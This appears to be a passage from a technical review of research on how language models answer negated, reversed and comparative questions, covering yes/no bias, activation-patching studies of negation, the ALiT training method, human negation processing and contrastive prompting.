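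The categories in *FramingQA* also overlap. In one example, a customer wants to take a national chain to small claims court, and the expected answer to "Is this a consumer question?" is "No" because the experts labelled it a courts question. It could reasonably be both, but a model that treated it as both would be marked wrong on the plain and negated versions without having misunderstood either.

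### Is there a general preference for "No"?

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models do the same, using questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?".

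In English, all five models rejected the first option 31% to 203% more often when it appeared in a yes/no question. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Four of the five models also answered "No" to "Do you disagree…?" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models preferred the word "No" regardless of what it meant.

That last comparison is misleading because a "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. A better check is to count the "No" answers to "Do you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?" together. A consistent model answers "No" to exactly one of the two for each item, so its "No" answers over the 3,394 English items should total 3,394.

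| Model | "No" to "Do you agree…?" | "No" to "Do you disagree…?" | Total | Difference from 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 | −889 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 | −682 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 | −952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 | −1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 | +59 |

On this pair of questions, four of the five models leaned toward "Yes" and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. All five rejected the proposed answer more often under both wordings than in the neutral version. They may have become more critical when asked to endorse something, or they may have favored the first option in the neutral version, which always listed the options in the same order. Parikh makes a related criticism, that the design can't separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree or disagree.

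Better-controlled studies do find that some models, but not all, lean toward "No". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same questions in a yes/no format and as a choice between two statements. The models favored the negative answer more in the yes/no format, especially when they lacked the relevant knowledge. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) switched which word stood for "positive" when models judged the sentiment of a text, and found that they favored both the word "No" and negative judgments.

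Models may lean toward "No" for reasons other than a preference for the word. In the moral stories of Huang and colleagues, models called an act wrong 22 points less often on average when the question used "wrong" or a similar term than when it used the opposite term. Someone who thinks an act is merely acceptable may answer "No" to both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" Consistent with this, the lean was larger for acceptable acts than for clear violations. Model judges can also answer "No" to both wordings when they grade other models' work.

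*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. Huang tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas, varying the question ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the printed options and the answer labels, so that a model could affirm a statement without saying "yes". On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last, but no clear pull toward rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning hardly favored either word, but had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming what the question proposed.

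Hasan and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because the word "Yes" is always the affirming answer in their prompts. Their figures might also differ with reasoning turned on. In Huang's tests, reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's lean and about half of Luna's, although Song and colleagues found that a chain of thought tended to strengthen the lean toward "No" in older models.

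Testers can also correct for answer bias after the fact. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) did this for 12 open-weight models and improved their scores, but the right correction depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the prompt format. So a correction measured on "Is it correct?" may not work for "Is it not correct?".

### How much is bias, wording or logic

The explanation for errors on negated questions differs between weak and strong models. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered "Yes" to 98.3% of these questions under both the prefix and the "not" wordings, so answer bias explains nearly all of its difficulty with them. Several of the smallest models behaved similarly. Because they gave the same answer to almost every question, their scores are little evidence of whether they understand negation.

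For the strongest models, most of the loss on "not correct" and "not valid" comes from the wording. Gemma 4 12B, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B lost 4 to 14 points when "correct" or "valid" became "incorrect" or "invalid", then another 54 to 64 points when the prefix became a separate "not". The first loss is a rough upper limit on the effect of a clearly expressed negation, since it also includes the disputed answers about invalid inferences. Gemma 4 31B lost almost nothing with "invalid to conclude", which avoids both the ambiguous "not" and the dispute.

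Faulty logic is easiest to see in the plain questions. In one template, two things are each probable, and the model is asked whether both together are probable. That inference is invalid, since two independent events with a 60% chance each have only a 36% chance of both happening. Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96.5% of the time when it concerned two people at one party, but only 56.5% when it concerned one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Qwen3 14B's rejection rate fell from 100% to 4%. These questions contain no negation, and a fixed preference for "Yes" or "No" would have affected both versions equally, so the models must have judged the same logic differently depending on the story.

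## What happens inside a model when a question is negated

Researchers can tell from a model's answers that it missed a negation, but not where in the computation the "not" lost its effect. They can look for that point in open-weight models, where they can record and change the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. Yoon and colleagues published the most detailed study of this kind in October 2026. They found that negating a question changes the computation in much the same way from one question to the next, but often too weakly to change the answer.

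### How often models repeated a right answer

The team built 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions from six existing collections. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts such as capitals and occupations. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds have questions about invented people, so a model has to reason from a supplied text. GQA and PTR have questions about pictures. A program negated the questions in four ways, using "not", "never", "by no means" or a contraction such as "isn't".

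The table shows averages over all six collections, except for Llama and OLMo, whose averages cover only the four collections without pictures. The repetition rates include only questions that the model answered correctly in their plain form.

| Model | Plain questions right | Repeated the answer when negated | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
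| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

When models did change their answers, they nearly always gave another answer of the right kind, such as a different city. How often they changed their answers depended heavily on the source of the question. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 74% of its answers about the pictures in GQA but only 35% of those about SynthWorlds.

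GPT-5.6 Luna graded all the answers, including its own. In a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, Luna's verdicts on repetition matched those of most human graders 98% of the time. The team did not run the same check on Luna's grading of its own answers.

The open-weight models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, even though knowing an answer well should make it easier to exclude. The trend was stronger in some models than in others, and it fits the earlier finding that negation blindness is worst for famous answers.

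Models also tended to reuse certain answers when questions were negated. If a model answers "Paris" to most questions about what is not a country's capital, that answer is right for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues compared questions whose original answer was the model's most common reply under negation with all the others. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and collection, models changed their answers less often on the first group. Part of this gap may be circular, however. If unchanged answers count toward the most common reply, an answer can become the most common just because the model often leaves it unchanged.

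### Swapping activity between two questions

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. A series of layers updates these numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and neurons then transform the numbers at each token separately. The model computes the first word of its answer from the numbers at the last token of the prompt, called the final position here.

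Activation patching tests which of these parts matter. As *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) explains, researchers exchange part of a model's internal activity for different values and measure how much the prediction changes. For negation, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and on "What is not the capital of Spain?", and record its activity both times.
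2. Run the negated question again, but replace the output of one component with its output from the plain question.
3. Check whether the model moves back toward "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues scored each swap by how far it undid the effect of the negation. They measured the new answer's lead as its log-probability minus that of the original answer. If the lead is +2 on the negated question and −6 on the plain one, a swap that brings it to 0 has undone two of the eight points, or 25%.

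### From "not" to a different city

The main analysis covers Gemma 3 12B on 1,540 pairs where it successfully changed its answer. Replacing the information that went directly from "not" to the final position undid only 1.3% of the effect. Replacing what went from "not" to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", undid 15.1%, with the largest effect in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, replacing what went from those words to the final position undid 21.9%, and doing the same for the remaining words of the prompt had an equally large effect. The negation therefore seems to reach the final position mostly through other words, though these percentages come from separate tests of overlapping routes and can't be added up.

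By layer 22, negating a question shifted the numbers at the final position in a similar direction whatever the question was about. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The shift is therefore closer to a general signal for a different answer than to a signal for a specific answer such as "Paris".

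The team tested whether this signal affects the answer by subtracting the average shift from the final position of negated questions. Gemma 3 12B then returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. When the team used one fixed layer per model, the subtraction raised the rate of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3 12B, from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, but left Llama 3.1 8B at 20%. The choice of layer may explain part of Llama's result, because subtracting at an earlier layer had more effect on its preferences.

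After the signal reaches the final position, three things change in the later layers:

- Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", the word they would normally use to retrieve "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons favor particular cities, and these tend to be the same ones whatever the original answer was.

The team then restored the most affected components to their values from the plain question and compared the results with those for randomly chosen components.

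| Components restored | Effect of negation undone | Random components |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

These few components clearly contribute, but restoring all of them leaves about two-thirds of the effect. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also traced negation to a small set of attention heads, in a much older and smaller model.

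Doubling the neurons' response to negation typically divided the original answer's probability by nearly 4,000, but it also divided the alternative's by about three. At that strength, the neurons made the alternative more likely relative to the original mainly by lowering the original's probability further, so describing them as promoting an alternative needs some qualification.

Yoon and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, a method for finding a few directions in a model's activity that control one feature of its answer. If the directions are right, swapping only those between two prompts should change that feature as predicted. The team found one set of directions that controlled the kind of answer, such as a city or a sport, and another that controlled which city or sport the model was most likely to name. Negation left activity along the first set largely unchanged and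 moved activity along the second toward the model's usual replacement answer. This explains why a failed answer is usually "Madrid", which is still a city, and hardly ever an unrelated word such as "banana".

### Why the original answer survives

The same changes appear when a model fails, but they are weaker. When Gemma 3 12B succeeded, one attention head gave "Spain" and similar words 36.3% of its attention on plain questions and 8.6% on negated ones. When the model failed, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Question difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others, and the head's average attention to those words was 8.5% when it succeeded and 16.2% when it failed.

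The team then tried to repair 606 failures by strengthening the changes. The model still repeated the original answer in 94.9% of these cases after the team removed what five such heads took from words like "Spain". That fell to 58.6% when they doubled the neurons' response instead, and to 57.6% when they did both, compared with about 98.5% when they altered random components. Amplifying the correction therefore often made it work, and nearly all of the gain came from the neurons. The test checked only whether the original answer survived, so some of the new answers may not have made sense.

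Yoon and colleagues suggest that models repeat confident answers when a question is negated because they have more support for those answers to overcome, but their own check doesn't confirm this. They measured how much the retrieval heads supported the original answer on plain questions. This support was no stronger when the model failed on the negated question than when it succeeded, and in Gemma 3 4B it was weaker. The link between confidence and repetition is only a correlation so far, and any extra support must come from elsewhere in the model.

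Zhou and colleagues propose that some attention heads are one possible source of errors on negated sentences. In the six models they tested, these heads, in the middle and later layers, promoted words associated with the subject even when the sentence was negated. From a chosen layer onward, the researchers prevented the final position from attending to any token except the first one and itself. This raised accuracy on negated sentences from 45–58% to 64–69%. They reported results for each model's best layer, which they chose using the same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

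This shortcut seems to develop early. In OLMo 2, accuracy on negated sentences dropped sharply near the start of pre-training, long before any instruction tuning, and then partly recovered.

The two studies also differ on what a successful negation looks like. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mostly construct a positive idea of what remains, for example by turning "not gas" into "solid". They had another model inspect the ten words the middle layers favored most. It found words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid", in more than 80% of examples, and signs that the layers were suppressing the excluded idea in just over 30%. But far more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", so this comparison is biased toward finding construction.

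The difference in the prompts may matter more. Zhou and colleagues used sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…", which name the thing to exclude, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires the model to recall Madrid. "The capital of Spain" also has no obvious opposite for the model to construct, so it makes sense that suppression plays a larger part in the results of Yoon and colleagues.

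### Do people do it differently?

According to Yoon and colleagues, people use the original answer to work out what to exclude, whereas models suppress that answer and promote one they tend to give. Asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, a person would think of Madrid, rule it out and name another city. This account of how people answer is a version of the two-step theory of negation, in which people first represent the positive idea and then reject it.

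Some evidence for the theory comes from the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) describes a 1983 experiment in which "A bee is not a truck" produced a larger response than "A bee is not an insect", although the first sentence is true and the second is false. The brain at first seemed to react to how well the nouns went together, regardless of the "not".

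In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 78 people as they rated phrases such as "not good" on a scale from bad to good. For "not good", the cursor first drifted toward "good" about half a second after the adjective appeared, then turned toward "bad" from 700 milliseconds. It ended nearer the middle of the scale than it did for "bad". Brain recordings from a related experiment suggested that "not" weakens the representation of an adjective without turning it into its opposite.

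Other results don't fit a fixed sequence of two steps. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) argued that the theory is hard to reconcile with how easily people use negation in daily life. In their experiment, when the context made the negation natural, as in "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous", the N400 depended on whether the negated sentence was true. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* (2024) describes the question as still vigorously debated.

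The number of alternatives also matters. Orenes (2021), in *"Looking at" Negation*, describes an eye-tracking study in which people heard "the figure is not blue" while looking at colored figures. If they knew the figure could only be blue or yellow, they looked at the yellow one after about 1.5 seconds. If it could have been any of four colors, they looked at the blue one within half a second. In her own experiment, Orenes showed 30 students printed words instead of pictures, to test whether people register the negation quickly and take longer only to find an alternative. The students looked at "no salad" very early and at the alternative, "soup", much later.

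Yoon and colleagues therefore probably overstate the contrast. Some theories of human negation also include suppression, and *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* discusses evidence that people use general-purpose inhibition soon after reading a "not". People also make a similar mistake. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) note that people who read "not X" tend to forget the "not" and remember "X". Yoon and colleagues also didn't give their questions to people, so they are comparing measurements of models with a theory about humans. Their results do show that a model's preferred replacement doesn't reliably adjust to the answer it has to avoid.

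### Training a stronger correction

If negation pushes a model in the right direction but not far enough, training could amplify the push. Yoon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. ALiT calculates a target for each negated question from the untrained model's own logits:

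target = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits)

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing scores for the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change that the negation caused. The method uses the smallest β, from 1 to a maximum of 20, at which some other token outscores the original answer by at least as much as the original answer outscored the next-best token on the plain question.

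Suppose a model gives Madrid a score of 10 and Paris 6 on the plain question, then 8 and 7 on the negated one, so it still answers "Madrid". Madrid's original lead was 4 points, so the target is a 4-point lead for Paris. Each unit of β takes 2 points from Madrid and adds 1 to Paris, so β must be about 2.7, which gives Madrid about 4.7 and Paris about 8.7. If Paris had started at 9, the target lead would have been 1 point, and the same changes would have put Paris ahead by 2 at β = 1.

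Training then moves the model's answers toward these targets and penalizes changes to how it answers plain questions. The team trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods, each with the same penalty. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of the borrowed answer relative to the original.

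The table shows results on the five collections that the team didn't use for training. The third column is the product of the first two. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each type of question.

| Method | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Changed and of the right kind | Variety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45% | 80% | 78.0% |
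| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 83% | 76% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 86% | 39% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 52% | 84% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52% | 84% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost eliminated repetition, but over 40% of the changed answers were no longer of the right kind. Unlikelihood training teaches a model what to avoid without teaching it what to say instead. DPO specifies an alternative, but it rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, which can widen even if both become less likely.

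After supervised fine-tuning, the model still gave the right kind of answer, but its answers varied much less. On PopQA, variety fell from 91% to 8%, so nearly every question of a given type got the same reply. The testers probably exaggerated this drop by always taking the model's most likely next word, because the training answers were drawn at random from many possibilities. A stock reply works unless it is the answer the question excludes. In those cases, fine-tuning made the model worse, and the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

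ALiT has the best overall balance, although supervised fine-tuning produced slightly more changed answers of the right kind. ALiT's advantage on questions that exclude the model's top answer is harder to judge. The published rates of 40.2% for those questions and 67.1% for the others can't average to the overall 85.0%, unless the overall rate covers different questions or weights them differently. The team trained only one model and tested it only on the four forms of negation used in training.

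### When the prompt contains all the facts

Models can do much better when they don't have to suppress an answer of their own. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim had to be true, had to be false or couldn't be determined.

| Assumption | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | True |
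| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | Unknown |

The hypothesis is that models separately determine whether the assumption and the claim describe the same event and whether one is positive and the other negative. The result is *r* = *m* × *a* × *c*, where *m* is 1 for the same event and 0 otherwise, and *a* and *c* are +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. A result of +1 means the claim is true, −1 means it is false, and 0 means its truth is unknown. In the second row, *r* = 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1.

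Three of seven models scored above 85% on all the behavioral tests, and the study examined two of them, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. When only one of three assumptions was relevant, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Adding or removing a "not" in the relevant assumption changed Qwen3-8B's preference between true and false 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

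The researchers then used distributed alignment search to find directions for each part of the hypothesis. Swapping the agreement directions between positive and negative sentences reversed the answer in over 99% of cases where the events matched. In a harder test, they started with prompts whose correct label was "unknown" and tried to produce a particular true or false answer. Swapping in only a match from one prompt or only an agreement value from another succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, while swapping in both succeeded 63% to 98% of the time, so the two parts work together. The directions learned from "did not" also worked for "never" and even for "failed to", which contains no negation word.

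The agreement directions did not transfer properly between prompts with matching events and prompts without them, so they may encode the choice between "true" and "false" more than an abstract comparison of two sentences. The hypothesis also fails for sentences such as "No one visited PlaceA", which rules out a visit by John without mentioning him.

These results show that some small models can combine negations accurately when all the facts are in the prompt, though the four weaker models scored below 60% when the events didn't match. Asking what is not the capital of Spain is harder even for the models that can do this, because they also have to recall the excluded answer and then find another to replace it.

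### Does more attention to "not" help?

A simpler remedy is to tell a model to watch for negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried this on about 90,000 true and false statements from García-Ferrero and colleagues' dataset. In one prompt, they warned the model about negation and "distractors" (words that make a statement nonsensical). In another, they listed words such as "not" and "never". In two others, they told the model that it was an expert on language or negation.

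The gains were small. The largest was 3.2 points, for IBM's Granite 3.0 2B, which rose from 57.8% to 60.9% with the warning about distractors. Qwen2.5-14B gained 1.7 points from the same warning but lost 0.6 points when the prompt listed negation words. All these models are now dated.

Granite's accuracy rose much more, from 7% to 32%, on statements altered with distractors when the prompt included the list of negation words. One such statement is "A use may be a document in certain contexts", which is false. The gain may largely reflect a bias toward answering "False", which would produce a high score if most of these statements are false. GPT-2 Large scored 86% on them without any warning, but only 50% overall. Granite's overall accuracy rose by only 2.5 points with the list, so if these statements make up more than about a tenth of the test, its accuracy on the rest must have fallen.

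Barreto and Jana also measured how much attention models gave to the last negation word in the input by adding up the attention weights on that word over all heads, layers and positions. Within each family of models, higher totals went with higher accuracy, with correlations from 0.82 to nearly 1. But each correlation rests on only three models, and Barreto and Jana call the analysis exploratory. Larger models also tend to have more heads and layers, which raises the total even if each head behaves the same way.

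Comparing prompts within one model avoids this problem, and the pattern doesn't hold in that comparison. The list of negation words raised Qwen2.5-14B's attention score from 621 to 830 but slightly lowered its accuracy. The warning about distractors lowered the score to 593 and raised accuracy. Total attention to a "not" doesn't show what a model does with the information. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, that information reached the final position mostly through other words.

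### From open questions to lists, and from quick answers to reasoning

Yoon and colleagues tested only open questions. They had built a version with an instruction about the incorrect option, but removed it to keep only the four grammatical forms of negation. The mechanism they describe may therefore only partly apply when a model has to pick a wrong item from a list.

When a question lists the possible answers, a model doesn't need to keep track of the category or come up with another city. It still has to suppress the right answer, and weak suppression could cause the same failure. The favorite replacement probably matters less, since Paris can't replace Madrid if Paris isn't on the list, but a preference for a certain letter or position could have a similar effect.

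Behavioral tests give mixed results on whether a list of answer choices makes negated questions easier. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 8B was negation-blind about twice as often on multiple-choice questions as on free-answer ones, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better on multiple choice. A direct test would repeat the patching on the same questions with and without a list, and check whether the same heads and neurons matter in both.

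The analysis of the mechanism also provides little evidence about models that reason before answering, because it examines the last token of the prompt, just before an immediate reply begins. Yoon and colleagues don't mention letting any model reason first, or say what settings they used for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Those two models might repeat themselves less often with a chain of thought, as Qwen2.5-7B did after Kim and colleagues trained it to reason at length.

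Reasoning could help because a model that has written "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need a different city" no longer has to retrieve and suppress "Madrid" in the same step. The excluded answer is already in the text it is working from. This resembles the two-step account of human negation, and it also makes the question more like those of Doan and colleagues, where the prompt states every fact. Nobody has yet traced the same heads and neurons through a chain of thought to check this.

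## Comparisons, and prompts that ask for a right and a wrong answer

A question can be reversed without using "not" or a negative prefix. If two rivers differ in length, the right answer to "Which river is shorter?" is the wrong answer to "Which river is longer?" The same two lengths determine both answers, so the questions form a paired test. People often ask for the shorter of two things, so a model should be unlikely to treat the wording as a mistake.

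Such pairs can be useful even without an answer key. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) is about advice that nobody can check against the truth. It describes a procedure that changes one word of a request, such as "better" to "worse" or "choose" to "avoid", and adds a short sentence explaining the change. A model that picks the same option both times has contradicted itself. This works only with two options, because knowing the best of five options isn't enough to identify the worst.

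### Larger and smaller

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared items on ten attributes, including river length, city population and chili pepper hotness. They matched each item with one from the lower half of its list and one from the upper half, which gave a mix of easy pairs and near ties. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and the researchers used each wording with the items in both orders.

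The ten open-weight models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy tended to fall when the question asked for the smaller item. The gap shrank as models grew and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Lehmann and colleagues chart the gap for each model but don't give the values.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. The researchers also asked the models for the numbers, such as the length of the Danube, and ranking the items by those numbers gave the right answer much more often than the models' direct choices did. A preference for the first or second item was the strongest bias in the study. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favored. But this preference can't explain the gap either, because it lowers accuracy equally in both directions if every pair appears in both orders.

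A tendency to name the better-known country is a more plausible cause. That country was also the more populous one in 68% of the pairs, so a model that always named it would score 68% on "larger" and 32% on "smaller". Chemical elements offer a check, because the familiar ones tend to be light. The better-known element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, so the same tendency would make "higher" the harder question.

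By the reversal formula from the scaling studies, a model with 55% accuracy on "larger" would score only 10 points lower on "smaller" if it misread the word every time. A model with 75% accuracy would score 50 points lower. Consistent misreading would have produced a bigger gap in the larger models, so their small gaps are good evidence that they usually took the direction into account.

Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points across both directions combined. In one case, reasoning helped because the model recalled different numbers, not because it compared the same ones more carefully. Asked directly for elevations, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686, wrongly making Mount Davis the higher of the two. When it reasoned about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 meters instead and correctly chose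 Mount Davis.

A test that states the quantities removes this uncertainty about recall. The prompts in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) give two measurements and ask which is larger or smaller, or heavier or lighter. The measurements come before the comparison word in some prompts and after it in others.

### "More" and "less" as hints

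A comparing word can also affect an answer when it only appears near the question. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems, each about two people. In one example, both people clean for 8 hours on Monday. Compared with Monday, the first cleans for half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, while the second does the reverse. The model has to say whether the second person's total is less than, more than or equal to the first's. In this example, the totals are equal.

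Each problem came with a neutral prompt or with one of six hints. Each hint used "more", "less" or "equal" in either a question ("Did Person A spend more…") or a remark ("Person A often spends more…"). The hint came at the beginning or the end, for 14 versions in all. The researchers tested six models and measured how often each gave a particular answer on problems where that answer was wrong.

The table shows two of the models when they had to reply with one word and the hint came last.

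| Hint | Sonnet 3.7 wrongly says "more" | Sonnet 3.7 wrongly says "less" | GPT-4o-mini wrongly says "more" | GPT-4o-mini wrongly says "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 69% | 27% |
| Remark with "more" | 25% | 46% | 96% | 4% |
| Remark with "less" | 58% | 20% | under 1% | 98% |
| Question with "more" | 20% | 47% | 82% | 16% |
| Question with "less" | 31% | 41% | 13% | 83% |

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that a comparative word such as "more" reliably makes models more likely to answer with the same word. GPT-4o-mini behaved this way, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't. After a remark containing "more", Sonnet's use of "more" fell and its use of "less" rose sharply.

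The likely reason is that the remark and the answer are about different people. If Person A often spends more, Person B probably spends less, and the expected answer describes Person B. Sonnet seems to have followed what the remark implied, while GPT-4o-mini repeated the word in the remark. This doesn't explain why questions with "more" and questions with "less" both pushed Sonnet toward "less". The researchers noticed part of this reversal and suggested that it might be caused by phrases they added in another experiment, such as "a woman" or "an Asian person". But the figures in the table come from prompts without those phrases.

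The models also scored close to chance without a hint. The published error rates imply that, with the neutral prompt at the end, Sonnet answered 37% of the problems correctly and GPT-4o-mini 34%. Random guessing would score 33%, and always answering "less" would score 40%. Both models had to do several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down, so hints may have influenced them so much because the models had little other basis for choosing an answer.

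The results with chain of thought support this reading. When the models could reason freely, most of the error rates in all six fell below 30%. The hints had more influence when the reasoning and the answer had to fit a fixed data format. In those cases, the models often calculated correctly and then described the result with the word from the hint. A model might write that Person A spends less than Person B, which is true, when the expected answer was that Person B spends "more". In some of the measured errors, therefore, the comparison is correct but the answer describes the other person. All six models date from before mid-2025 and have successors.

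### Asking for both answers at once

So far, words that reverse a question or lead models away from the right answer have mostly made them less accurate. Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, found that mentioning wrong answers could make them more accurate. The method adds "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" after a question. After the model writes both, a second prompt asks for the correct one, and only that answer is scored.

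The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. Only AQUA is multiple choice, with five options per question. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are dated.

| Added instruction | AQUA | GSM8K | AddSub | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 35.9% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Give a correct answer | 71.7% | 75.9% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| Give one correct and one wrong answer | 62.2% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
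| First the correct answer, then a wrong one | 58.7% | 89.7% | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| First a wrong answer, then the correct one | 69.3% | 86.1% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| Think step by step | 70.1% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 97.7% |

The main result is GPT-4's rise on GSM8K from 35.9% to 88.8% when the prompt asked for both a correct and a wrong answer. But asking only for a correct answer brought it to 75.9%, so the request for a wrong answer accounts for about 13 of the 53 points. The rest probably came from getting the model to write out its working. An ordinary request to think step by step did slightly better than asking for both answers.

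Yao concludes that giving the correct answer first generally works better, but the evidence is thin. That order scored 3.6 points higher on GSM8K and 0.7 higher on AddSub, tied on MultiArith, and scored 10.6 lower on AQUA. Small changes in wording mattered about as much. Replacing "wrong" with "incorrect" raised the AQUA score by 4.3 points, and replacing "Let's" with "Please" lowered the GSM8K score by 6.8.

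The exception for multiple-choice questions does not hold on every dataset. On AQUA, GPT-4 scored 9.5 points lower when asked for a wrong answer as well as a correct one than when asked for a correct answer alone. On CommonsenseQA, also multiple choice, it scored 1.2 points higher. Yao suggests that choosing one option from a list already rules out the others, so a separate wrong answer adds little. But asking for more wrong answers, up to four, raised accuracy on AQUA, while one or two were generally best on the other datasets.

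The method worked much less well than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on tasks with many small steps. In one task, GPT-4 had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. It scored 33.2% when asked for a correct and a wrong answer, and 98.6% when thinking step by step.

### Right and wrong reasoning as examples

Other prompts show the model wrong answers instead of asking for them. Chia, Chen and colleagues (*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 four solved problems, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one. A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. GPT-3.5 then had to solve a new problem correctly.

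Scores on all seven test sets were higher than with examples that contained only correct reasoning. The gain was 9.8 points on GSM8K, 3.9 on AQuA (the same algebra questions that Yao used) and 16.0 on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions. Part of the improvement made up for a weak baseline, because on three of the seven sets, examples with correct reasoning had done worse than examples with no reasoning.

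The mistakes did not have to be realistic to help. In a preliminary test on GSM8K and Bamboogle, correct examples alone averaged 55.0%. Adding explanations with faulty logic raised this to 60.8%, while adding ones with shuffled numbers or names raised it to 66.6%. Explanations about an unrelated subject, such as hair length in a problem about chocolates, raised it to 64.9%. If models were learning which errors to avoid, realistic errors should have helped most.

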